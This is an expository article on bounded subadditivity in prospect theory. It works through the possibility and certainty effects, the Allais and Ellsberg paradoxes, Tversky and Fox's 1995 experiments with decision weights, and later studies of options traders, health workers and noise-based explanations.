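# Bounded subadditivity: Tversky and Fox on the possibility effect and the certainty effect

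## Prospect theory and the two ends of the probability scale

Bounded subadditivity is the principle that an event affects a decision more when it makes an impossible outcome possible, or a possible outcome certain, than when it only makes a possible outcome more or less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Craig Fox proposed it in 1995 in *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*. If someone buys every ticket in a raffle, the first makes winning possible, the last makes it certain, and each one in between only improves the odds. Tversky and Fox found that people's choices followed this pattern in gambles with known chances and in bets on real events such as football scores and temperatures.

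### Expected utility and the Allais choices

The theory that the principle departs from is expected utility, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. It concerns prospects, that is, options that yield stated outcomes if stated events occur. To value a prospect, the theory multiplies the utility of each outcome (its subjective worth, u) by the outcome's probability and adds up the products:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

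In expected utility theory, utility need not be proportional to money. A second million may be worth less to a person than the first, and someone whose utility grows more slowly as money increases will be risk averse, preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. But the theory requires utility to be weighted by probability itself, so five extra percentage points of chance at a prize add .05 times the prize's utility, whether they raise the chance from 0 to 5%, from 40 to 45% or from 95 to 100%. The utility of money therefore has to account for a person's whole attitude to risk. Psychologists found this odd from early on. Wakker (2025) recounts in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* that Preston and Baratta explained the first experiment on risky choice in 1948 by a weighting of probabilities, and that economists commonly attributed their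 analysis to a lack of understanding.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that test expected utility theory. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the sure million. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many people choose the chance of $5 million. No utility function allows both answers. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the sure million means that u($1 million) > .10u($5 million) + .89u($1 million). Subtracting .89u($1 million) from each side leaves .11u($1 million) > .10u($5 million). The second answer implies the opposite.

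Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, tested a version of Allais's problem with moderate sums in Israeli pounds, when the median family in Israel netted about 3,000 a month. Of 72 respondents, 82% chose 2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When a 66% chance of 2,400 was removed from both options, 83% preferred the remaining 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Most respondents (61%) made the majority choice both times.

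These were hypothetical choices, and later work has made the Allais pattern look less dependable. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited*, 2022). It tends to appear when the hypothetical prizes are high, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when each lottery is presented as a simple list of chances. It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the best and worst outcomes.

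Kahneman and Tversky also found evidence against expected utility with a different design. They offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure sum. When both chances were a quarter as large (25% for the 3,000, 20% for the 4,000), 65% chose the larger prize. Expected utility ranks the two options the same way in both cases. Something similar happens at the bottom of the scale, where 72% of another group preferred one chance in a thousand of winning 5,000 to a sure 5, the gamble's average payoff.

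The economist Richard Zeckhauser gave an example that involves both ends of the probability scale but no money prizes. Suppose a person must play Russian roulette but can first pay to remove one bullet from the gun. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, even though each purchase cuts the chance of death by one sixth. If anything, there is an economic reason to pay more in the second case, because money is worth less to someone who is less likely to live to spend it.

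### Decision weights in place of probabilities

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky built to accommodate such choices, changes both halves of the expected utility formula. Its value function v applies to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. A decision weight w(p) replaces the probability. A prospect that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is then worth

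w(p)v(x)

with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) always equalled p, the weighting would be that of expected utility.

A decision weight differs from a belief. Anyone betting on a fair coin will agree that the chance of winning is one half, yet the weight that Kahneman and Tversky infer from people's choices is likely to be below .5. They therefore distinguish overweighting, where a small stated chance influences a choice more than its probability warrants, from overestimation, where a person thinks a rare event is more likely than it is. In a laboratory gamble with printed odds, only overweighting should occur. Outside the laboratory, both can increase a rare event's influence on a choice at the same time, which makes them hard to tell apart.

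Weighting each probability separately can value a prospect with many outcomes above its largest prize. Imagine ten prizes of $90, $91 and so on up to $99, each with a 10% chance. If each 10% chance has a weight of .14 and value is proportional to money, the gamble is worth about $132, though it can never pay more than $99. The 1979 theory avoided most such cases by covering only prospects with at most two non-zero outcomes and by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options before weighing any options. The economist John Quiggin proposed the lasting solution in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman adopted it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992).

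In this cumulative version, the weight of a gain is the function w applied to the chance of getting that outcome or better, minus w applied to the chance of getting something better. For losses, the same rule runs from the worst outcome upwards. The weights of the ten prizes above now add up to 1, and the gamble is worth less than $99, as it should be.

Applied to the Allais gamble, the rule gives the $5 million a weight of w(.10) and the $1 million a weight of w(.99) − w(.10). The popular answer to the first choice then requires, in millions,

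v(1) > w(.10)v(5) + [w(.99) − w(.10)]v(1)

and the popular answer to the second requires w(.10)v(5) > w(.11)v(1). Put together, they yield

1 − w(.99) > w(.11) − w(.10).

The value function no longer appears in the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on how much a person values a million dollars. Anyone who gives both popular answers puts more weight on the step from 99 to 100% than on the step from 10 to 11%.

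### The fourfold pattern

Tversky and Kahneman measured weights over a wide span of probabilities. They brought 25 graduate students in for three one-hour sessions each and had them choose, again and again, between a prospect and a series of sure amounts. The point at which a student switched gave the prospect's cash equivalent. The medians for chances of winning or losing $100 were these:

| | Gain of $100 | Loss of $100 |
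|---|---|---|
| 5% chance | $14 (risk seeking) | −$8 (risk averse) |
| 95% chance | $78 (risk averse) | −$84 (risk seeking) |

The students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, well above its average payoff of $5, but they valued a 95% chance at only $78, below its average of $95. Their attitudes to risk reversed for losses. A 5% chance of losing $100 felt as bad as a sure loss of $8, the same attitude that leads people to buy insurance, while a 95% chance of losing $100 felt only as bad as a sure loss of $84. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern, with some noise in individual choices.

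A curved utility function for money cannot explain these answers, as three more medians from the experiment show if we treat them as the answers of a single person. A 50% chance of $100 was worth $36, so under expected utility $36 has half the utility of $100, and $50 must have more than half. A 50% chance of $50 was worth $21, so $21 has more than a quarter of the utility of $100. But a 25% chance of $100 was worth $25, so $25 has exactly a quarter, and the person would have to value $21 above $25.

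In prospect theory, the weighting function lies above the true probability at the low end of the scale and below it at the high end. A 5% chance gets too much weight, which makes a possible gain more attractive and a possible loss more frightening. A 95% chance gets too little, which makes a likely gain less attractive and a likely loss less frightening. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this shape to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change matters less the further it is from a boundary. Money has one boundary, the reference point between gain and loss, while probability has two, impossibility and certainty. The function is therefore steep near both ends and shallow in between.

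### What five percentage points are worth

How steep and how shallow can be read off a curve in Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, a companion paper that gives the mathematics of the principle. They fitted it to the median weights of the 40 participants in a study by Tversky and Fox:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), with γ = .69 and δ = .77.

If both parameters were 1, w(p) would equal p. A γ below 1 makes the curve steeper near the ends and flatter in the middle, and a δ below 1 lowers the whole curve. With the fitted values, an even chance has a weight of about .44, and the curve changes from overweighting to underweighting at a probability of about 30%.

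Raising the chance of a prize by five percentage points adds more weight at either end of the scale than in the middle. Going from 0 to 5% raises the weight from 0 to .092. Going from 40 to 45% raises it from .368 to .401, an increase of .033, and going from 95 to 100% raises it from .854 to 1, an increase of .146. Under expected utility theory, each increase would be .05. If the prize is $100 and value is proportional to money, the five points are worth about $9.20 at the bottom, $3.30 in the middle and $14.60 at the top.

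The curve can also be applied to the Allais choices. It gives the last percentage point before certainty a weight of .052 and the step from 10 to 11% a weight of .009, so the inequality holds easily. This is not quite enough to predict the paradox. In the original version, a person will give both popular answers only if $5 million is worth between 1.06 and 1.36 times as much to them as $1 million, which requires a very flat value function. In the 1979 version, the corresponding limits are 1.02 and 1.16, and 2,500 pounds is 1.04 times 2,400, so an ordinary value function is enough. On these numbers, the theory predicts some of the fragility that the review found, because the extra weight on certainty cannot make up for the larger prize when the top two prizes are too far apart.

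The figure for the last percentage point is less reliable than the others because it depends on how the formula behaves just below certainty. Tversky and Kahneman described the weighting function as "not well-behaved near the endpoints", where people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it.

### When nobody states the odds

All of this concerns decisions under risk, in which the person knows the probabilities, rather than decisions under uncertainty, in which the person does not. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, as Rakow recounts in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Prophet* (2010). Most important decisions are made under uncertainty. For example, a patient agreeing to an operation or a plaintiff going to court does not know the exact odds. The 1979 version of prospect theory applied only to stated probabilities. The 1992 version also covered uncertain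 events, by giving each event A a weight W(A) that is 0 for the impossible event, 1 for the certain one, and never lower for an event than for some part of it. Those conditions allow almost any pattern of weights. The pattern also cannot be described as steep at the ends and flat in the middle, because that describes a curve plotted against probability, and here there are no given probabilities to plot against.

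Researchers can still take one event and compare its effect in different places. Tversky and Kahneman did so with 156 money managers, using the change in the Dow Jones index between one day's close and the next. In the first problem, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The second problem removed the $25,000 for a change below 30 from both options, and 77% preferred $75,000 for a change above 35 to $25,000 for a change of 30 or more. Of the managers, 53% gave both majority answers. Stanford students betting on a football game against Berkeley, some of them for real money, showed the same pattern.

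These are the Allais choices again, with no probability anywhere in them. Call a change of 30 to 35 points B, and a change above 35 points C. Write S for the certain event and S − B for everything except B. By the same steps as before, the two popular answers imply

W(S) − W(S − B) > W(B or C) − W(C).

Taking B away from certainty reduces the decision weight more than taking it away from an event that was merely possible. This comparison doesn't require knowing how likely B is, because B is the same event on both sides. The 1995 paper restated the idea about both ends of the scale as comparisons of this kind between events, which an experimenter can test on the weather or a football match as easily as on a lottery.

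## Lower and upper subadditivity: definition, measurement and the 1995 experiments

Let A and B be two events that cannot both happen, such as a temperature below 60°F tomorrow and a temperature above 80°F. Write A∪B for the event that one or the other happens, and S, as before, for the certain event. Bounded subadditivity consists of two inequalities:

W(B) ≥ W(A∪B) − W(A) (lower subadditivity)

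1 − W(S − B) ≥ W(A∪B) − W(A) (upper subadditivity)

Both conditions have the same right-hand side, which is the weight a bet gains when it pays on B as well as on A. Lower subadditivity, or the possibility effect, means that B adds at least this much weight when there was previously no chance of winning. Upper subadditivity, or the certainty effect, means that removing B from a sure thing reduces the weight at least as much as removing it from A∪B. The money managers' bets on the Dow Jones were an example of the upper condition, where B was a change of 30 to 35 points.

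With known probabilities p and q in place of the events, the conditions become

w(q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p)

1 − w(1 − q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p).

The name comes from the first line, which can be rearranged as w(p + q) ≤ w(p) + w(q). The weight of two chances combined is at most the sum of their separate weights. The second line is the same property for weights measured down from certainty.

The Allais choices test the upper condition, and Tversky and Wakker construct a counterpart for the lower one. Suppose a person turns down a sure $40 for a gamble with a 60% chance of $100, a 5% chance of $40 and a 35% chance of nothing. Both options are then improved by replacing a 5% chance of $40 with a 5% chance of $100. The sure thing becomes a 5% chance of $100 with $40 otherwise, and the gamble becomes a 65% chance of $100. If the person switches to the first option, the change had more effect where it made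 $100 possible than where it raised the chance of $100 from 60% to 65%. By the same algebra as before, w(.05) > w(.65) − w(.60), whatever the person's value function. The two sides are .092 and .037 on the fitted curve given earlier.

Tversky and Wakker also use the lower condition to explain why people undervalue insurance that only halves the chance of a loss. Under this condition, eliminating the remaining half of the risk removes at least as much weight as halving the full risk.

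### Why the conditions need boundaries

The two conditions can both hold without restriction only if w(q) and w(1 − q) always add up to 1. Setting p + q = 1 in the lower condition gives w(q) ≥ 1 − w(1 − q), and setting p = 0 in the upper condition gives the reverse inequality. If both held, an even chance would need a weight of exactly .5, but the fitted curve gives it .44. The curve also gives the last five percentage points before certainty more weight than the first five, which violates the lower condition if p + q is allowed to reach 1.

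Tversky and Wakker therefore apply the lower condition only where p + q ≤ 1 − ε, and the upper one only where p ≥ ε′. With these boundary constants, each condition compares a step that touches one end of the scale with a step that stays clear of the opposite end. For uncertain events, two unlikely events E and E′ replace the constants. The lower condition applies when W(A∪B) ≤ W(S − E), and the upper one when W(A) ≥ W(E′). For the fitted curve, the lower condition requires ε = .07 and the upper one needs no boundary.

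Wakker (1998), in *A Correction of Tversky, Amos & Peter P. Wakker (1995)*, acknowledged that the definition Tversky and Wakker printed was flawed. It required only that some pair of constants exist for which the conditions hold. If both constants are 1, the lower condition applies only when p + q is 0 and the upper only when p is 1, so every weighting function satisfies the definition. The version for events had the same flaw, because E and E′ could both be the certain event. The remedy is to fix the constants first and then check whether a person's weights satisfy the conditions for those values. Wakker recommends .10 for both.

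With the constants fixed at .10, the definition excludes some functions, such as w(p) = p². This function fails the lower condition because it gives the first 20 percentage points a weight of .04 and the next 20 a weight of .12. Tversky and Wakker mention that one of the four people Allais studied in 1988 had a curve of this general shape. They call violations rare and cite a 1992 study by Lattimore, Baker and Witte in which the estimates for only five of 114 people conflicted with the principle.

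Both inequalities compare one difference with another, so they do not imply that people overweight small probabilities. For example, a person might have w(p) = .8p for every chance short of certainty, with a jump to w(1) = 1. This person gives a 5% chance a weight of .04 and underweights every other uncertain chance too. The lower condition holds as an equality, because adding a chance of q anywhere below certainty adds .8q to the weight. The upper condition holds because removing q from certainty lowers the weight by .2 + .8q. Tversky and Wakker's formal results assume a function without jumps, but a curve that follows .8p up to 99% and then climbs steeply to 1 also satisfies both conditions.

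Even strict lower subadditivity does not imply that people overweight small chances, which is a separate empirical question. If w(p) = .8p − .1p² below certainty, each equal increase in probability adds slightly less weight than the one before it, yet a 5% chance still has a weight slightly under .04.

### Two gaps and a slope

To measure the effects, Tversky and Wakker take the amount by which each condition holds:

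D(p, q) = w(p) + w(q) − w(p + q)

D′(p, q) = 1 − w(1 − q) + w(p) − w(p + q)

The indices d and d′ are the averages of D and D′ over all pairs of probabilities that satisfy the boundary conditions. Under expected utility, both are zero. The sensitivity index is s = 1 − d − d′.

These numbers are easy to interpret if the weighting function is nearly straight except close to the ends. Suppose w(p) = a + bp in the middle. Substituting this into the definitions gives D = a and D′ = 1 − a − b for any chances in the straight part. So d is the height of the line when extended to zero probability, and d′ is how far the line falls short of 1 when extended to certainty. The remainder, s, is the slope b. Across Tversky and Fox's three studies of chance, the median estimates were .07 for d, .16 for d′ and .76 for s. In the middle of the scale, ten extra percentage points therefore added about .076 to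 the decision weight, compared with .10 under expected utility.

The experimenter can do the same calculations for events without stated probabilities, using W(A), W(B) and W(A∪B) in place of the weights of chances. But there is no natural way to average over all possible events, so the experimenter averages over the pairs in the experiment. A difference in s between two sources, such as the stock market and the weather, could therefore partly reflect which events the experimenter chose.

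### The three studies

Each study in *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty* compared chance with two uncertain sources, where a source is a family of events of the same kind. The chance events were draws from an urn whose contents the participants knew. Across the studies, the uncertain sources were the point spreads in a basketball playoff game and the 1992 Super Bowl, the weekly change in the Dow Jones closing value, and the temperatures in San Francisco and Beijing. The second study had 40 participants.

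Researchers cannot observe a decision weight directly, so they usually start from a cash equivalent, as in the 1992 experiment. If a bet pays x when A happens and its cash equivalent is C, then v(C) = W(A)v(x), so W(A) = v(C)/v(x). Calculating W(A) therefore requires an assumption about the value function v. The 1992 median cash equivalents were $14 for a 5% chance of $100 and $78 for a 95% chance. If value is proportional to money, the weights are .14 and .78. If value grows as the .88th power of money, they are .18 and .80. Switching from the first assumption to the second widens the gap at the bottom and narrows the gap at the top, so their total hardly changes. An error about the value function can therefore distort the balance between the lower and upper effects more than it distorts s.

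Tversky and Wakker's companion paper, which cites the then forthcoming work as "Tversky and Fox (1994)", reports these medians:

| Study | Source | Lower effect (d) | Upper effect (d′) | Sensitivity (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | .06 | .10 | .81 |
| 1 | Basketball | .21 | .19 | .61 |
| 1 | San Francisco temperature | .20 | .26 | .51 |
| 2 | Chance | .05 | .19 | .75 |
| 2 | Super Bowl | .15 | .23 | .57 |
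| 2 | Dow Jones | .12 | .22 | .67 |
| 3 | Chance | .11 | .14 | .72 |
| 3 | San Francisco temperature | .27 | .23 | .50 |
| 3 | Beijing temperature | .28 | .32 | .42 |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the rows do not always add up to 1.)

Every lower and upper effect was significantly above zero, for both chance and the uncertain sources. Both effects were larger for each uncertain source than for chance in the same study. People responded less to a change in likelihood when they had to judge the likelihood themselves. Tversky and Wakker conclude that experiments with stated odds give only a lower bound on how much uneven weighting makes people depart from expected utility.

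The upper effect exceeds the lower one for chance in all three studies, but among the uncertain sources the order reverses for basketball and for San Francisco temperature in the third study. The probability at which overweighting turns into underweighting also varies. If the weighting function is treated as a straight line, this point is d/(d + d′), which is 38%, 21% and 44% in the three studies when calculated from the chance medians.

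In the second study, 32 of the 40 participants were less sensitive to the uncertain sources than to chance. The mean s was .61 for the Super Bowl and the Dow Jones together and .75 for chance. All 40 participants had an s below 1 for the uncertain sources, and 38 did for chance. People with a low s for chance also tended to have a low s for the uncertain sources (a correlation of .53), and Tversky and Wakker take this as a sign that sensitivity is an important difference between decision makers. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because a mistake about someone's value function affects both of that person's scores.

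Another test did not use estimated weights. Suppose a person is indifferent between winning $100 on a 20% draw from the urn and winning it on a temperature below 50°F, and likewise between a 30% draw and a temperature above 70°F. The person then chooses between a 50% draw and a bet that pays on either temperature event. Expected utility implies indifference again. Someone less sensitive to temperature than to chance will prefer the draw, because the two temperature events lose more weight when combined. In the reverse version of the test, the first bets pay unless an event happens, and the less sensitive person prefers the temperature bet. For all five uncertain sources, Tversky and Fox's participants departed from indifference significantly more often in the predicted direction than in the opposite one. This is better evidence for lower sensitivity than the table, because all the bets have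 the same prize and the test therefore requires no assumption about how people value money.

### Liking a source and responding to it

Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1992 that people's willingness to bet on an event depends on the source of the uncertainty as well as its degree. The best-known case is the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, in which people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Tversky and Wakker call this pattern source preference. In their definition, a person prefers one source to another if they are indifferent between betting on an event from the first source and betting on an event from the second, but would rather bet against the first event than against the second.

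Source sensitivity is logically independent of source preference. Stanford students, who lived near San Francisco, preferred betting on San Francisco temperature to betting on chance, yet their decisions responded less to changes in likelihood when the bet was on temperature. They also preferred betting on chance to betting on Beijing temperature.

The indices show how this is possible. Sensitivity depends on the sum of d and d′. If we subtract D′ from D, most terms cancel, leaving W(B) + W(S − B) − 1. The difference d − d′ therefore measures how attractive it is to bet on a source in general, both on its events and against them. In the third study, the medians imply that the weights of an event and its complement added up to about 1.04 for San Francisco temperature, .97 for chance and .96 for Beijing temperature, which matches the order of the students' preferences. The calculation is crude,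 however, and in the first study it puts San Francisco temperature slightly below chance (.94 against .96).

Knowledge probably explains much of this preference. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) found that when people consider themselves knowledgeable, they prefer betting on their own judgment to betting on an equally probable chance event, and will even pay a significant premium to do so. They don't have this preference when they consider themselves less knowledgeable, which a general aversion to unknown probabilities cannot explain. On this view, people dislike betting on Ellsberg's unknown urn because it makes them feel ignorant, whereas they don't feel ignorant about the weather in a familiar city.

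Aversion to a source and low sensitivity to it both make an uncertain bet on a likely event less attractive than a chance bet. Wakker points out in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief* (2004) that they have opposite effects for unlikely events, because low sensitivity raises the weight of a remote possibility. People may then be indifferent between betting on an unlikely uncertain event and on an equally unlikely draw, or may prefer the uncertain event. Several experiments have found this preference, though others gave mixed results.

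### The stockbrokers and two awkward urns

Tversky and Wakker also describe a simpler test, in which 113 stockbrokers made three choices about the temperature in New York at 4 p.m. on April 1, 1991. A second set of choices replaced the gains with losses of the same size.

| Bet on $5,000 | Bet on $2,000 | Chose the $5,000 bet (gains) | Chose the $5,000 bet (losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60°F | 70°F or above | 65% | 34% |
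| Above 80°F | Below 70°F | 58% | 29% |
| Below 60°F or above 80°F | Any temperature | 32% | 72% |

Each bet in the last row combines the two above it. Under expected utility, the value of a combined bet is the sum of the values of its parts, so anyone who takes the $5,000 bet in the first two choices must take it in the third. With gains, a majority took the $5,000 bet in each of the first two choices, but a majority took the $2,000 bet in the third. Bounded subadditivity can explain this pattern. The two extreme temperatures together carry less weight than the sum of their separate weights, so the combined $5,000 bet is worth less than the sum of its parts. The combined $2,000 bet is certain to pay, which makes it worth more than the sum of its parts if the upper effect exceeds the lower one.

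For gains, a mixed group of people who all followed expected utility could have produced the majority choices. Although 65% and 58% chose the $5,000 bet in the first two rows, as few as 23% may have chosen it both times, and 32% chose it in the third. The better evidence is that 31% of the brokers individually gave all three majority answers, which was the most common pattern. The losses are stronger evidence against expected utility, because at least 37% must have chosen the $2,000 loss in both of the first two rows, but only 28% chose it in the third. For losses, 35% of the brokers gave all three majority answers, again the most common pattern.

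The principle should also fail in some situations. Tversky and Wakker imagine an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100, some red and some green in unknown proportion. The chances of drawing an even red ball and an even green ball are unknown, but the chance of drawing an even ball is one half. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities may give "even" more weight than "even red" and "even green" combined, which violates lower subadditivity.

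Ellsberg's three-color urn is a real case of the same problem. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or amber in unknown proportion. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer red to amber, so black and amber each weigh less than a known chance of one third. But "black or amber" is a known chance of two thirds. The combination therefore gains weight relative to chance, whereas lower sensitivity to uncertainty would require it to lose weight. Wakker adds that the choices violate subadditivity itself if the value function is not too curved.

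Wakker learned of the problem from the economist Martin Weber in March 1993. Tversky answered that the information in this urn has an exceptional structure and that most laws have exceptions in a domain as rich as uncertainty. The exception is at least recognizable, because the separate numbers of black and amber are unknown but their total is known, so the missing information cancels out when a bet covers both colors.

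## Whether the effect comes from belief, choice or noise

Someone who bets on a draw from an urn knows the chance of winning, while someone who bets on the weather has to judge it. The lower sensitivity to uncertain sources in the 1995 studies might therefore arise in the judgment, before any choice. Tversky and Fox's two-stage model separates the two steps. A person first judges the probability of an event A, which gives q(A), and then weights that judgment as if it were a known chance:

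W(A) = w(q(A))

### Two places where subadditivity can arise

For the first stage, the model relies on support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 1994. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events. Each description has some support, σ, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

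q(A) = σ(A) / (σ(A) + σ(not A))

Unpacking a description (spelling out what it includes) tends to bring more evidence to mind. For example, a person might judge that tomorrow's temperature has a 20% chance of being below 50°F and a 30% chance of being between 50 and 60°F, but give only a 45% chance when asked about a temperature below 60°F. The judged probabilities of the parts add up to 50%, which is more than the judged probability of the whole.

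The formula also makes the judged probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1, so 1 − q(S − B) equals q(B). If a person uses these judged probabilities unchanged as decision weights, so that w(p) = p, the lower and upper conditions become the same inequality, q(B) ≥ q(A∪B) − q(A). Subadditive judgments alone then produce a possibility effect and a certainty effect of equal size.

The weighting function can also produce both effects on its own, as it does for draws from an urn. The table applies each stage to the temperature example, where B is a temperature below 50°F and A is one between 50 and 60°F. The weighting function is the earlier curve for Tversky and Fox's data, with γ = .69 and δ = .77.

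| | Lower effect | Upper effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive judgments, no weighting | .05 | .05 |
| Additive judgments (50% for the whole), fitted weighting | .09 | .20 |
| Subadditive judgments, fitted weighting | .13 | .23 |

Subadditive judgments add a similar amount to the lower and upper effects, and the medians from the 1995 studies roughly fit this pattern. On average, the lower effect was .13 larger for an uncertain source than for chance in the same study, and the upper effect was .10 larger.

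### Options traders and a ladder of temperature bets

Professional options traders seem to lack the second stage. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) asked a group of them to price gambles with known chances and bets on the future values of stocks. The traders priced the gambles at their expected value, as people would if w(p) = p and value were proportional to money. Their prices for the stock bets still showed both the possibility effect and the certainty effect, which Fox and colleagues attribute to subadditive judgments of probability. Belle, Cantarelli and Belardinelli (2024), in *Bounded subadditivity in management decisions*, report that there were 88 traders and quote the original paper as saying that years of experience with these stocks "were not sufficient to expunge subadditivity".

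Traders price gambles for a living, so the study is poor evidence about how other people treat known chances. Students in the 1995 studies showed both effects for draws from an urn, where the chances were known and did not have to be judged. The two groups' results suggest that either judgment or choice can produce the pattern on its own.

Fox and Tversky's *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty* (1998) combines both stages to predict decisions, using judgments that follow support theory and a weighting function for known chances. One experiment concerned the 1995 professional basketball playoffs, and another concerned the indicators of a simulated economy. The results fitted the two-stage account but violated an inequality that follows from expected utility. If there is one bet on each team, and each bet pays the same prize if its team wins the championship, the full set guarantees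 one prize. Under expected utility, the values that a person who is not risk seeking gives to the separate bets will therefore never add up to more than the prize.

Wu and Gonzalez (1999), in *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty*, looked more closely at the middle of the scale with a ladder of choices about temperature. The riskier option pays a large prize x on an event A, while the safer option pays a smaller prize y on A or B. Each further rung adds another event C to both options, and C always pays y. In prospect theory, a person takes the riskier option if

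W(A)[v(x) − v(y)] > [W(A∪B∪C) − W(A∪C)]v(y)

The left side is the same on every rung. The right side depends on how much weight B adds to whatever already pays, so people should choose the riskier option more often where B adds little. Under expected utility, B always adds the same amount, so the choice should never change. On the five rungs, 19, 56, 60, 48 and 23% of people chose the riskier option, so B seems to have added the most weight near the two ends and the least in the middle.

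Wu and Gonzalez also found that judged probabilities were subadditive only at the ends of the scale. Away from the ends, adding an event raised the judged probability by about the same amount, whatever the probability was before. Belief can therefore help explain the extra weight of the first or last step, but any gradual change in weight between them has to come from the weighting function.

### Why one weighting function is not enough

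The simple two-stage model cannot explain Ellsberg's result, the preference for the known urn. In the unknown urn, nothing favors either color and the two judgments must add up to 1, so a person judges the chance of red to be one half, the same as in the known urn, which has equal numbers of each color. Both bets get the weight w(.5), so the person should be indifferent between them. The model also cannot explain the opposite pattern, in which Heath and Tversky's participants paid a premium to bet on their own judgment.

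One response is that these preferences depend on comparing bets. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (1995), Fox and Tversky found that people avoided the vague bet when they evaluated it alongside a clear one, but this aversion seemed to disappear when they evaluated either bet alone. A single weighting function might then be adequate for bets that people evaluate alone.

Kilka and Weber (2001) asked 55 students about the share prices of a German and a Japanese bank, and used both their probability judgments and their decisions to separate the judgment stage from the weighting stage. The weighting function differed between the two stocks, so differences in judgment could not account for all of the difference in decision weights. To account for this, the model needs a separate weighting function for each source of uncertainty. That version fits the evidence better but loses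 much of the original model's appeal, because a researcher can no longer measure w with an urn and use it to predict bets on anything else.

Source theory, which Baillon, Bleichrodt, Li and Wakker published in 2025, also gives each source of uncertainty its own weighting function. But it infers probabilities from people's choices instead of asking for them, and these inferred probabilities are additive. The subadditivity of the traders' stock prices would then come from their weighting function for stocks, whereas Fox and colleagues attribute it to the traders' beliefs. We cannot tell from prices alone which description is right. We could tell from the traders' stated probabilities, but only if we accept these as a measure of what the traders believe.

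### An experiment with health workers

Belle and colleagues tested the two effects directly by stating the probabilities, so participants didn't have to judge them. They asked 3,980 employees of a regional healthcare system in Italy, most of them nurses or nurse assistants, to imagine that colleagues had invited them to join a project. Each person read one of 16 scenarios, which gave the project's chance of success with and without their help. They then moved a slider to show how many hours, from 0 to 100, they would give the project over the next year.

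On average, the workers offered 41.7 hours when their help could make success certain and 35.3 hours when it could only make a possible success more likely. Belle and colleagues conclude that there is a certainty effect. The workers offered 34.7 hours when their help made an impossible success possible. This was not significantly different from the 35.3 hours, so the researchers report no possibility effect.

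These averages combine very different starting points. The individual scenarios allow closer comparisons, between a step that touches an end of the scale and the step next to it:

| Step at the end | Hours | Neighboring step | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 33.8 | 1 to 2% | 28.2 |
| 99 to 100% | 41.5 | 98 to 99% | 35.1 |
| 0 to 10% | 35.6 | 10 to 20% | 36.9 |
| 90 to 100% | 42.0 | 80 to 90% | 42.5 |

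Both effects appear for steps of one percentage point and are about the same size, but neither appears for steps of ten. Belle and colleagues did not test these pairs, and picking four comparisons out of 16 averages can mislead. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that only certainty matters.

The workers also seem to have preferred projects that were likely to succeed anyway. For ten-point increases, the hours rose from 35.6 at a starting chance of zero to 42.5 at a starting chance of 80%. This trend alone would make the hours higher at the top of the scale than in the middle, and lower at the bottom, which would exaggerate the certainty effect in the averages and hide a possibility effect.

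Hours are a rough measure of decision weight. Raising a project's chance from 90 to 100% is ten times the improvement of raising it from 99 to 100%, yet it received only half an hour more. Each worker saw a single scenario and may have had little idea how many hours one percentage point should be worth.

### Noise in place of weighting

The difficulty of putting a value on a chance may itself explain the flat middle of the scale. Researchers have proposed many versions of this idea, and Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, built theirs on the assumption that people have only an imprecise sense of what a gamble is worth to them. They therefore compromise between that sense and an intermediate default, the answer they would give without thinking. For a gamble that pays $1 with probability p, the average answer of someone with no aversion to risk is

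λp + (1 − λ)m

where m is the default and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is smaller when the problem is harder.

This is a straight line, so it gives the indices from the 1995 studies directly. The lower effect is (1 − λ)m, the upper effect is (1 − λ)(1 − m), and the sensitivity index s is the slope λ. People who moved a quarter of the way from the expected value towards a default of 30% of the prize would produce roughly the 1995 medians for chance (.07, .16 and .76), even without a weighting function.

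The same formula can produce subadditive judgments. If people pull their probability judgments towards 50%, their judgments for two mutually exclusive events will add up to more than their judgment that either event will happen, by (1 − λ)/2. Noise could then explain the subadditivity in both stages of the two-stage model.

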